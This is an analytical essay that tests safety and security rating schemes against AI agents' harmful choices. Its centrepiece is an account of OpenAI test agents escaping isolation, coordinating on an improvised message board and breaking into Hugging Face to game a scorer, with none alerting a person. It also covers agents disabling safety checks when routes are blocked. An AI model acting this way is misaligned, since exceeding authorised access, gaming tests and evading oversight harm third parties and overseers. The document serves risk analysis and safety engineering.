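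OpenAI's own tests reverse the order of the two models. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also found Astra significantly less likely to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings. OpenAI has an interest in favourable results, but these don't necessarily contradict AISI's. Astra may be more careful than Sol in everyday work and still be more likely to attack when given a hacking task without filters. In that case, no single propensity figure could rank the two models correctly in both settings.

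### Can one trait predict behaviour on new tasks?

If these rates came from a stable trait, a tester could measure that trait once and use it to predict what the agent would do in untested situations. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to do this with the hill-shaped curve described earlier, in which a model is likely to succeed at a task if its hidden propensity θ lies within the task's acceptable band.

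In one example, a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model chooses it if its risk aversion is within a band from −3 to 1. A very reckless model is below the band and gambles on the $500, while a cautious one is above it and takes the $10.

The researchers adjust the curve so that the chance of success is 1 in the middle of the band and about one half at its edges. If r is half the width of the band, they replace the slope a with a′ and set the scaling factor A as follows:

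a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

In the example, r is 2, so a slope of 1 becomes about 1.65. The predicted chance of choosing the best option is then 100 per cent at θ = −1, 54 per cent at θ = 1 and 17 per cent at θ = 2.

The researchers gave 12 models about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each trait. GPT-4.1 had assigned a band to each question, and the researchers estimated θ as the value that best explained the right and wrong answers. They also told the models to behave as though they had more or less of the trait, at seven different levels. For most models and traits, the estimated θ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level. The method therefore detects real changes in behaviour, but the results also show that a line in the prompt can change the trait.

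They then tested whether propensities helped to predict success on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service entrance questions. They scored predictions by the probability of ranking a question the model gets right above one the model gets wrong, where 0.5 is guessing. When they trained the predictor on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, adding propensities to capabilities raised this probability by 0.019 on average, or about two more correct rankings per hundred pairs, with an improvement for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.0068). When the predictor had already seen questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.38).

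The gain was larger on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is encouraging because a safety assessor also has to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But the gain is small, and it concerns correct answers to exam questions. The traits were risk aversion, a preference for red over blue, introversion and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, none of which is dangerous in itself. The researchers leave agents that work on long tasks to future research, so it is not yet known whether a trait such as "willingness to bypass a safety check" would be stable enough to predict anything.

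### A rate for a particular situation

Until such a trait is found, the tests give a rate only for one agent in one kind of situation. The share w from the first section therefore depends on the situation as well as the agent.

Any single figure is an average over the situations that the tester happened to include. The 5.1 per cent in *Instrumental Choices* gives all eight versions equal weight, although nobody knows how often an official route is blocked in real offices. For an employer whose rules forbid the shortcut, the relevant rates are 1.9 per cent with the route open and 17.6 per cent with it blocked. If one task in a hundred is blocked, the average is

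0.99 × 1.9 + 0.01 × 17.6 ≈ 2.1 per cent

If half of them are blocked, it is 9.8 per cent, even though the agents behave exactly the same in each situation.

A rate for the update agent would therefore have to come with a description of the test, including whether the agent had another way to install the update, whether it could complete its job by reporting the blocked check, how many times someone told it to try again, and what the setting that disables the check was called.

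## How would the two automotive schemes score an agent's harmful choice?

In the same month as AISI's unplanned test, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. The case involved no cars or injuries, and neither automotive standard covers anything like it, so every score below is illustrative.

### The task and the break-in

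The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the instructions prohibited every other route and stated that using one would count as failure. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could redact confidential details.

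Many of the tasks had no solution. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI counts 198 of 898 tasks (22 per cent) that no model has solved. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent are impossible to solve using the specified weakness. OpenAI's count may be lower because its scoring apparently checked only the flag, so an agent could pass without using that weakness.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But they needed software packages, which they fetched from a shared internal server. On 8 July agents found a way through this server to the internet, and began leaving notes for each other on it. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board over the next few days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. A day later agents were running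 their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to parts of its systems. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

People had made this easier. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. It had also trained the research model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent, and had sometimes rewarded it for going out of bounds. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp but had no permitted way to set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward.

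OpenAI had also received warnings. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the package server, and around then an internal team noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the routes it knew about, then resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) had failed as much as security had.

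### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents' main motive was to learn how to fool a scorer that they believed would check their records. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was apparently not running such a check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

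Wijk and colleagues had AI models use the agents' recorded reasoning to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and they consider the two motives hard to tell apart. With either motive, the agents broke into Hugging Face to get a good score, not to harm the company.

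This fits the definition of a harmful choice, since an agent with an impossible task could have stopped. The agents also often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part because the activity looked malicious. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

The case is less clear for agents that joined because others asked them to. Of the 100 agents, 25 had an assignment from another agent or a share in a division of labour. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, a classification of AI failures, separates agents that go wrong on their own from agents redirected by an outside instruction. It places the incident in the first group, as a mix of gaming the score and exceeding authority. Yet Cisco's rule puts a case in the second group if a tool's response introduces the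 new direction, and an assignment on a message board is close to such a response. The agents that started the attack had no such assignment from a person.

### An ASIL anywhere from A to D

ISO 26262 counts only physical injury and damage to health as harm, as Schildbach notes, so the break-in would be S0 and receive no ASIL. If the agents had instead broken into a system whose failure could kill, such as a server that sends brake software to cars, the severity would be S3. Controllability would be C3, because OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and so could not have intervened.

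With S3 and C3, exposure decides the rest, and the engineer has to choose which situation to grade. The obvious candidate is a task that the agent cannot complete by the permitted route. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22 per cent that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up on the board:

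(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

How common that situation is depends on what the engineer compares it with. The 22 per cent in this table comes from OpenAI's count and rests on the assumption that all tasks are equally long. The other shares are invented.

| Situation | Share of running time | Exposure | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task, within ExploitGym | 22% | E4 | D |
| Unsolvable ExploitGym task, if the test takes up 10% of all agent time | 2.2% | E3 | C |
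| The same, if the test takes up 1% of all agent time | 0.22% | E2 | B |
| Unsolvable task, very long run and message board together | Arises less than once a year | E1 | A |

OpenAI's own description supports the last row, because OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. But only the impossible tasks are a situation that an agent happens to meet. OpenAI had trained the model to persist, and the agents wrote the messages themselves. Counting the persistence or the messages as part of the situation would lower the grade because of the system's own behaviour, which the ASIL is supposed to control.

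Impossible tasks are also common outside this test. OpenAI concedes that faulty infrastructure and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. E3 or E4 therefore seems easier to defend than E1, though nobody has published what share of their time agents spend on such tasks.

### Was it a malfunction?

ISO 26262 has no suitable category for an agent's choice as a cause of harm, whatever the ASIL. A choice is not a physical failure of a part, so it would have to count as a systematic fault, for which the standard requires careful development but sets no target rate. However, a systematic fault produces the same failure whenever its conditions recur. Most agents on the board joined the attack and a few did not, although they were copies of the same two models in much the same position. A tester could count how often agents make the choice, as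 with a random hardware failure. The standard limits incident rates for software only where a manufacturer relies on a record of past use instead of the usual development process.

The choice also may not count as malfunctioning behaviour. Schildbach quotes the standard's 2011 definition, which covers a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to the design intent". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which sounds like a deviation from intent. But nothing in the model had broken. It was persistent and worked with other agents, as OpenAI had trained it to do.

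Whether an agent's harmful choice counts as a malfunction depends on whether "design intent" means a specification or what the developers would have wanted. If it means a specification, and nobody specified what the agent should do with an impossible task, then nothing it does with that task can be a malfunction. If it means what the developers would have wanted, then any behaviour they regret afterwards is a malfunction, and an engineer cannot look for that in advance.

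The package server is a much easier case. It was meant to supply software packages, but it forwarded requests it should have refused. An engineer could define the isolation around the agents as the item, list "lets an agent reach the internet" as its malfunction, and rate the result without having to classify the agent's choice. This is probably the best use of ISO 26262 here, but the resulting ASIL would apply only to the isolation, not to the agent.

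### Whose effort should the analyst rate?

ISO/SAE 21434 counts financial, operational and privacy damage as well as injury, so an analyst can rate the break-in without imagining a crash. But it defines an attacker as a person, group or organisation, so the analyst has to decide whether to rate the effort people would need for the same attack or the effort it took the agents.

The attack-potential method gives these illustrative scores:

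| Factor | Human team, one month | Human team, six months | The agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Specialist expertise | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 26 | 1 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |

A human team would need several kinds of expert, which scores 8 points. The team could work from public information with ordinary computers. Hugging Face's servers are always online, but stolen credentials can stop working, so the window of opportunity is "easy" rather than "unlimited".

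Time is difficult to score because nobody knows how long people would have taken, and the score jumps from 4 to 17 points once the work takes more than a month. That jump moves the feasibility from the highest of four classes to the lowest. Suppose, for illustration, that 700 agents each did what a person could do in two days. Those 1,400 days of work would take a team of 50 people 28 days and a team of ten people 140 days. The large team's attack would be in the highest feasibility class and the small team's in the lowest, though both teams attack the same servers in the same way. If the impact is major, the risk value is 4 for the large team and 1 for the small one. A company that only reduces risks rated 3 or higher would ignore the small team's attack.

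For the agents, nearly every factor scores zero. They took less than four days to get from first reaching the internet on 8 July to running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, which adds one point. Nobody had to recruit experts because the model supplied the expertise, and OpenAI supplied the computers. An analyst might instead count the agents' skill as that of several experts and add points because their stolen credentials could have stopped working. The total would then be 10, which still gives a high feasibility rating.

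Breier and Hou's distinction between the first attacker and those who repeat a known method is another reason to base the rating on the agents' own effort. They expect methods to spread over the long service life of a car, but here it took hours. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal confidential data. Another agent repeated it and posted the instructions, and hundreds of others turned to the attack the same day. Only the first agent had to invent the method, so a rating based on that effort would have been out of date within hours.

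Neither of the other two approaches accounts for how long an attack takes. The attack-vector mapping rates the break-in high because the attackers came in over the internet. In the CVSS approach, an internet attack of low complexity that requires no access rights or help from a user scores the maximum of 3.89. If the analyst considers the attack complex, the score falls to about 2.22, still more than twice the limit for "very low". Both approaches would give the same scores if a criminal gang carried out the same attack.

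### Two agents with the same score

The two schemes should fail most clearly when two agents are equally able to do harm but differ in how often they choose to do it. AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks are a poor test of this, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also differ in skill.

OpenAI has a cleaner comparison, in which the underlying model, and so most of its skill, stayed the same. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and general instructions that OpenAI uses in its products, instead of the sparser instructions for research models. That factor is OpenAI's own best case, and the product software may also have made some attacks harder, so the model's inclination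 could have changed less.

Suppose, then, that agent A chooses a harmful means in 100 of every 1,000 blocked tasks and agent B in one. They have the same access and the same skill, and both work on a system whose failure could kill. The frequencies and scores are illustrative:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful choices per 1,000 blocked tasks | 100 | 1 |
| Severity, exposure, controllability | S3, E3, C3 | S3, E3, C3 |
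| ASIL | C | C |
| Attack potential | 1 (high) | 1 (high) |
| CVSS value | 3.89 (high) | 3.89 (high) |
| Attack vector | Network (high) | Network (high) |
| Risk value at severe impact | 5 | 5 |

Exposure is meant to grade how often a system meets a dangerous situation. If an engineer tried to include the difference by defining B's situation as "the agent has decided to cheat", exposure would instead grade how often the system misbehaves. B needs a thousand blocked tasks for every harmful choice, but a security analyst could argue that it therefore takes longer only if the tasks came one after another. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these experiments, and many ran side by side. If 20,000 agents like B each met a blocked task in the same week, about 20 of them would choose a harmful means, and the elapsed time would still score one point.

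### Is it prudent to assume the worst?

A defender of the security scheme can accept all this and still argue that both agents should get a high rating, because an agent's inclination may change with a new prompt or model version, while an engineer can control its access.

The July case gives this reply some support. If OpenAI had assumed that its agents would attack whatever they could reach, it probably wouldn't have let thousands of them share a package server that had a route to the internet. Its plans since then are closer to that assumption, since they allow for any single workload, service or machine being compromised and rely on several independent barriers.

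The assumption is therefore sound as a rule for building barriers, but it is much less useful for deciding which agent to deploy or whether a precaution works. A hundredfold reduction in harmful choices would not change the risk value, so a company that relied on the rating would have no reason to pay for that reduction. If every capable agent with useful access gets the top rating, the company also couldn't use the rating to decide which agent needs attention first.

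The scheme also doesn't reliably assume the worst. An analyst who pictured ten human experts would have rated the break-in "very low", the lowest class available. Imagining a malicious attacker can also miss an agent's motive. Someone listing what attackers might want from Hugging Face would have thought of stolen models, ransom and sabotage. Few would have added learning how another company scores a test, let alone learning about a check that company was not running.

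### The agent as an insider

Security analysts already deal with insiders, people who have legitimate access and may misuse it. An agent resembles an insider more than an outside attacker. In June, OpenAI's agents started with credentials that OpenAI had issued to them and used them to obtain administrator rights on the package server, as a dishonest employee might.

The comparison leads to sensible precautions, such as giving each agent its own credentials and only the access its task requires. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July, but this did not prevent the break-in.

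It does not improve the rating, however. Breier and Hou's closest equivalent is the workshop, which has authorised access to a car for hours or days and scores 4 points for the window of opportunity. Suppose the update agent from the first section has the same access as a mechanic, and that disabling the brake check takes less than a day (0 points), a proficient person (3), restricted information (3) and standard equipment (0):

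0 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 10

The feasibility is high. An honest mechanic and a vengeful one both score 10, as do agents A and B. The workshop profile describes only someone's access, so a garage owner has to judge the mechanic's character by other means.

Those other means don't transfer well to agents. An employer can look for debts or grievances, but the agents' motive arose from an impossible task and a mistaken belief about the scorer, so there was no such sign to find beforehand. Employees also differ from one another, so hundreds of them are very unlikely to join a burglary within a day, whereas about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one model. A company may also rely on honest coworkers to report an insider, but when Wijk and colleagues searched the records for agents that considered alerting a person, they found between three and six, and none of these did so.

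The comparison also covers only part of the attack, because the agents were insiders only at OpenAI. At Hugging Face they were outsiders using credentials they had found online. Hugging Face did not control what access OpenAI gave its agents, and would have had to rate them like any other intruder.

### A chain of decisions, accidents and choices

The break-in needed more than the agents' choice. Cisco observes that humans set the objective while the agents coordinated and chained the actions, but people also contributed through the conditions they created and the warnings they set aside. Each scheme picks out different links:

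| Link | Kind | ISO 26262 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training rewarded some workarounds | Human decision and accident | Systematic fault, if it counts as a malfunction | Not rated |
| OpenAI switched off the classifiers | Human decision | Part of the item's design | Missing protection |
| Some tasks had no solution | Accident | Exposure | Not rated |
| The package server gave a way out | Accident | Systematic fault | Step in the attack path |
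| Staff let the tests go on after warnings | Human decision | Partly, through controllability | Not rated |
| Agents decided to attack | Agent's choice | Systematic fault at most, normally with no target rate | Taken for granted |
| Hugging Face had exposed credentials and flawed servers | Accident | Outside the item | Steps in the attack path |

Using both schemes would cover more of the chain than using either alone, because the safety engineer would notice the impossible tasks and the security analyst would notice the exposed credentials. But neither would estimate how often an agent with an impossible task goes on to attack someone, even though OpenAI's later experiments suggest that this rate can vary by a factor of 100.

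The links also depend on each other, which makes the chain more likely than separate ratings would suggest. In an ordinary fault analysis, an engineer might multiply the chance of an impossible task by the chance that the isolation happens to be faulty. But the agents went looking for a fault because their tasks were impossible, and whatever one of them found, the others could use. Suppose that each agent with an impossible task has a chance of one in a thousand of finding a way out. The chance that at least one of n such agents finds it is

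1 − 0.999ⁿ

if they search independently. This is 0.1 per cent for a single agent, 63 per cent for 1,000 agents and more than 99 per cent for 5,000. With a shared message board, one success is enough for all of them.

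## Which other rating methods fit an agent's choice better?

Engineers can rate how much an agent could control and what could stop it, even if they don't know how often an agent with an impossible task will attack somebody. Engineers of weapons, rockets and aircraft already rate ordinary software in a similar way, because they don't trust estimates of how often it will fail. Car makers have another method for systems that cause harm while working as designed.

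### Hardware gets a probability and software doesn't

*MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is the US Department of Defense's system safety standard. Its process also applies to hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. The tables below come from the 2012 edition, but GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists a September 2023 amendment as the current version.

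Engineers first grade the severity of a mishap. It is "catastrophic" if it causes a death or a loss of at least $10 million, "critical" if it causes a permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million, and "marginal" if it causes a lost working day or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything less is "negligible". Because financial loss counts, an engineer could rate the Hugging Face break-in without imagining a crash, and would grade it critical if it had cost $2 million.

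For hardware, the engineer combines severity with the probability of the mishap. An appendix gives example values:

| Level | Probability of the mishap |
|---|---|
| Frequent | At least 1 in 10 |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million |

A catastrophic mishap with a remote probability is a "serious" risk, and one with an occasional probability is a "high" risk. The probability levels cover all the events leading to the harm, whereas the exposure grade in ISO 26262 covers only the situation. The appendix also tells engineers to define the fleet size, which doesn't affect an ASIL.

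According to *MIL-STD-882E*, software needs a different approach because determining how likely a single software function is to fail is "difficult at best". Historical data don't help, since programmers generally write software for one application, and engineers can't estimate its reliability as they would for hardware.

These reasons apply only partly to an agent. An ordinary program normally gives the same result every time it runs with the same input and in the same state, so repeated runs can't be used to measure a failure rate. An agent's choices vary from run to run, so a tester can count how often it makes each one. But the point about applications still holds, because the count depends heavily on the task. In the office tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, for example, agents took forbidden shortcuts far more often when the official route was blocked.

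### Five categories of control

*MIL-STD-882E*, Smith's (2012) conference talk on the standard, divides the software procedure into four steps. Engineers start from a known hazard, determine how much control the software has over it, look up how much analysis and testing the software needs, and check whether that work was done.

The second step uses the software control categories, which rate how much autonomy and authority software has over a hazardous function:

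| Category | What the software can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware that matters for safety, with no planned way for anyone or anything else to detect a problem and step in |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else has to complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant and independent protections against each hazardous condition |
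| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no information that matters for safety |

Category and severity together give a software criticality index:

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
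| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software's safety in depth. At index 2 they can omit the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also omit the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

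An index of 1 in this table means only that the software needs a lot of scrutiny, even though the table looks like a risk matrix. The index does not depend on how likely the software is to cause a mishap. Engineers assess the risk after doing the required work, which may have made a mishap less likely.

If they don't do that work, the omission counts as a high risk at index 1, a serious one at index 2, a medium one at index 3 and a low one at index 4. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. This would be a sensible default for agents, because a company that knew nothing about an agent's choices would have to record a high risk instead of leaving the rating blank.

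The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends a similar method for commercial rockets. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2020) combines the severity of a hazard with the software's degree of control, meaning its importance in causing or preventing that hazard. It covers software that can endanger the public by working as intended as well as by failing. One example is software that receives bad data and carries on, "doing the right thing under the wrong circumstances". An engineer using this definition wouldn't have to decide whether an agent's choice was a malfunction.

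### What can an agent control?

Suppose the update agent installs brake software on its own, and nothing checks the result before the car drives off. The agent is in category 1 and the possible harm is catastrophic, so its index is 1. If a mechanic has to complete each installation and the car has its own redundant protections, the agent is in category 3 and its index is 2. The company can work out the index without knowing how often the agent would disable a check.

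The July agents are much harder to place. OpenAI meant to isolate them, so an engineer working from the design would have concluded that they controlled nothing that mattered for safety. That would have put them in category 5, the bottom of the scale, which requires no safety analysis. But within days the agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. If they had instead reached a server that sends brake software to cars, their own actions would have moved them to category 1, the top of the scale.

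Ordinary software usually has only the authority its designers gave it, but an agent may seek more. The category therefore has to reflect the control an agent could acquire, and someone has to decide how much additional control to assume.

*MIL-STD-882E* has a rule that helps a little. When engineers include older software in a larger "system of systems", they should reassess its control category and examine its interfaces. OpenAI's package server, for example, posed little danger while it only supplied software packages, but it became the agents' route to the internet. To apply the rule to agents, however, engineers would have to reassess everything the agents might reach, including other companies' servers.

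The categories also can't distinguish between agents with the same access. Agents A and B from the previous section would get the same index, although A makes harmful choices a hundred times as often as B.

### Code analysis for a neural network

In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) found that the required work may be impossible for machine learning. Engineers can assess traditional software by reviewing its code, but existing methods can't analyse a trained model that way. Testing every possible input isn't practical either, even for small systems.

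The example is a fictional system, built from technology that the US Navy was researching. Two identical robots each carry a hazardous package to the same person. They follow satellite navigation until they are close, then a neural network finds the recipient from camera and infrared images. Other people nearby look similar in profile, and delivering to the wrong one would be catastrophic. If the network decides alone, its index is 1, which requires a code analysis that engineers can't meaningfully perform.

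They recommend reducing the software's autonomy. For example, the robot might release the package only after a person confirmed the recipient and independent checks agreed. With enough such protections, the network could move to category 3 and index 2. Category 3 is the best available for software that controls hardware capable of catastrophic harm, or that supplies safety-critical information about it.

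This is good advice for agents too, but a less demanding index doesn't make the network easier to understand. Index 2 still requires an analysis of architecture and design, and the study lists as an open question what such an analysis could mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. The safety gain comes from the added checks, so the index is a fair guide only if they work.

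### Does supervision make software less dangerous?

Under these categories, less autonomous software counts as less dangerous, but Van Eikema Hommes objects that semi-autonomous operation isn't necessarily less risky than full autonomy. In aviation, operators have lost track of which mode a semi-autonomous system was in, which led to hazardous situations. Someone who supervises an agent could also approve its actions out of habit or misjudge a warning. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert about the agents' test two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

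The objection has a limited effect on the index. Autonomous software (category 1) and semi-autonomous software (category 2) get the same index when the harm is catastrophic, marginal or negligible. Semi-autonomous software needs less scrutiny only when the harm is critical.

It matters more for category 3, which requires less analysis than categories 1 and 2 for every severity except negligible. That category depends on independent protections, and Van Eikema Hommes notes that engineers may find independence very hard to verify early in development, when they make the assessment. Agents make this even harder. A company might use a second AI model to review the first one's actions, but if both are copies of the same model, an argument that leads one to break a rule may well have the same effect on the other. Rating software by severity alone, which Van Eikema Hommes considers the truly conservative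 approach, avoids giving credit for supervision that may not work.

### Counting the protections that remain

An appendix to *MIL-STD-882E* suggests another way to rate software once the analysis has found a defect. The engineer assumes that the defect has shown itself and counts what still stands in the way of a catastrophic or critical mishap:

| Independent protections left | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | High |
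| One | Serious |
| Two | Medium |
| Three | Low |

From "serious" downwards, a protection can be a technical interlock or a human action.

This method would suit the update agent fairly well, because the engineer has to find out what the agent can change but doesn't have to predict what it will choose. If the agent has switched off the brake check, the car's gateway would still reject the altered settings, and a mechanic would still test the brakes before returning the car. Two protections remain, so the risk is medium. If the agent also has permission to reconfigure the gateway, the gateway no longer counts as independent of the agent, and the risk is serious.

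Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, turns this idea into a calculation. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures lead to a mishap. Smith sets the probability of every software failure to 1, as a US military handbook recommends when no analysis supports a lower value, and then calculates the probability of the mishap. The calculation uses nominal probabilities of 1 in 10,000 for hardware failures and 1 in 1,000 for operator errors.

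If the mishap is then certain, the software is probably autonomous. A probability from about 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 100 million suggests category 2, and a probability from 1 in 100 million down to 1 in a trillion suggests category 3. Smith offers these limits as a rule of thumb. He demonstrated the method on a fictitious launching system, which can't show whether the limits predict real accidents.

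For an agent, a software failure probability of 1 means that it always makes the harmful choice. If a mechanic overlooks the disabled brake check once in 1,000 times and an electronic lock fails once in 10,000, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is

1 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 1 in 10 million

This is category 2 on Smith's scale. But the sum treats the agent as a component that has already failed and does nothing more. A persistent agent could try the lock again, and if each attempt had an independent chance of 1 in 10,000, it would get through within 10,000 attempts with a probability of 63 per cent. It could then submit 1,000 altered updates to the mechanic and get one past with the same probability. If it kept what it had gained at the first barrier while it worked on the second, it would pass both with a probability of about

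0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 40 per cent

Assuming the worst about an agent therefore has to include assuming that it will keep trying, unless something limits the number of attempts.

Smith's launcher also shows a danger of using a lower value. With every software failure set to 1, the probability of an accidental launch is about 1 in a million. When he lowers the software value to 0.1, the launch probability falls by a factor of nearly 270,000, to about 4 in a trillion. This steep fall suggests that the tree multiplies the probabilities of several software failures as if they were independent (five of them would give 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000). If one agent controlled all those software functions, a single decision could trigger every failure at once, and reducing its harmful choices tenfold would reduce the launch probability only tenfold. A tester who measured a real rate for the agent and entered it for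 every software failure in the tree could therefore make the system look thousands of times safer than it was.

### Severity alone for aircraft software

DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, goes further and leaves out the degree of control too. Engineers set the software level only by how badly anomalous behaviour could affect safety. Van Eikema Hommes reports that DO-178C takes this approach because nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can for random hardware failures. It also rejects software reliability models because they are based on the probability of random failures.

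Aviation still uses probabilities for the aircraft as a whole. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) notes that a catastrophic failure condition must have a rate below one in a billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers therefore work with a target rate for the whole condition and use rigorous development for the software's part in it.

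A company that used severity alone couldn't justify less scrutiny by pointing to an agent's good test results. This helps if the agent behaves better when it notices it is being tested. However, agents A and B would again get the same rating, and severity is hard to determine when an agent might escape. The worst result inside OpenAI's intended test environment would have been a spoiled test, but with internet access it depended on what the agents could break into.

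DO-178C also assumes that engineers have already defined the safety requirements for the whole system. If nobody specified that an agent must stop when its task is impossible, developers could carefully meet every requirement they were given and still build an agent that doesn't stop.

### Harm without a malfunction

Werling and colleagues use potholes to illustrate a gap in ISO 26262. If a car maker's definition of an automated driving system doesn't require it to adapt its speed to bad roads, then driving into a pothole at full speed isn't a malfunction, so nobody will assess the danger or add a protection against it. The same gap exists for an agent with an impossible task if nobody has defined what it should do.

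ISO 21448, released in June 2022, covers such cases. It deals with hazards from functional insufficiencies, which can be technical limits or gaps in the specification. A triggering condition is a circumstance of use that leads to hazardous behaviour in a system that has not malfunctioned.

Putze and colleagues describe an automated car behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The first insufficiency is a limit of the technology, because the car's sensors can't observe the truck's load well. The ice is the triggering condition, and the hazardous behaviour is that the car doesn't adjust its distance. The second insufficiency is in the specification, because the planned evasive manoeuvre isn't good enough for a falling load. It is triggered when the ice comes off the truck.

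The update agent fits this pattern without much strain. The insufficiency is that its instructions and training don't reliably make it stop when a check blocks an update. The blocked check is the triggering condition, and switching it off is the hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if the driver then needs brakes that don't work. An engineer could describe all this without calling the agent faulty or malicious, so ISO 21448 has a better place for an agent's choice than either of the two main automotive standards. (It shares ISO 26262's definition of harm as injury to people, however, so the Hugging Face break-in itself would fall outside it.)

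### From an acceptable rate to a test

ISO 21448 also gives engineers a reason to count how often the hazardous behaviour happens. An acceptance criterion defines when the risk is no longer unreasonable, and engineers use a value called a validation target to argue that they have met the criterion.

BMW's engineers illustrate this with a system that keeps a car in its lane. If the system steered out of the lane with extreme force, the driver couldn't correct it, even with both hands on the wheel. That hazard is rated ASIL D, and a simple limiter on the steering can prevent it. If the car only drifts out gently, the driver can probably steer it back, so the hazard needs no ASIL. For this second hazard, Werling and colleagues suggest setting an acceptable rate under ISO 21448, such as one failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours.

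The figure is only illustrative, but it shows how much the driver contributes. At 400 hours of driving a year, each car would drift out of its lane about once every two and a half years. That rate is 100,000 times the 10 FIT limit for hardware failures at ASIL D.

To show that the system meets the criterion, engineers could set a validation target of 3,000 test hours without a failure. If the true rate were one failure every 1,000 hours and failures came at random, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours would be

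e^(−3000/1000) ≈ 5 per cent

so a clean test would be reasonable evidence that the rate was lower.

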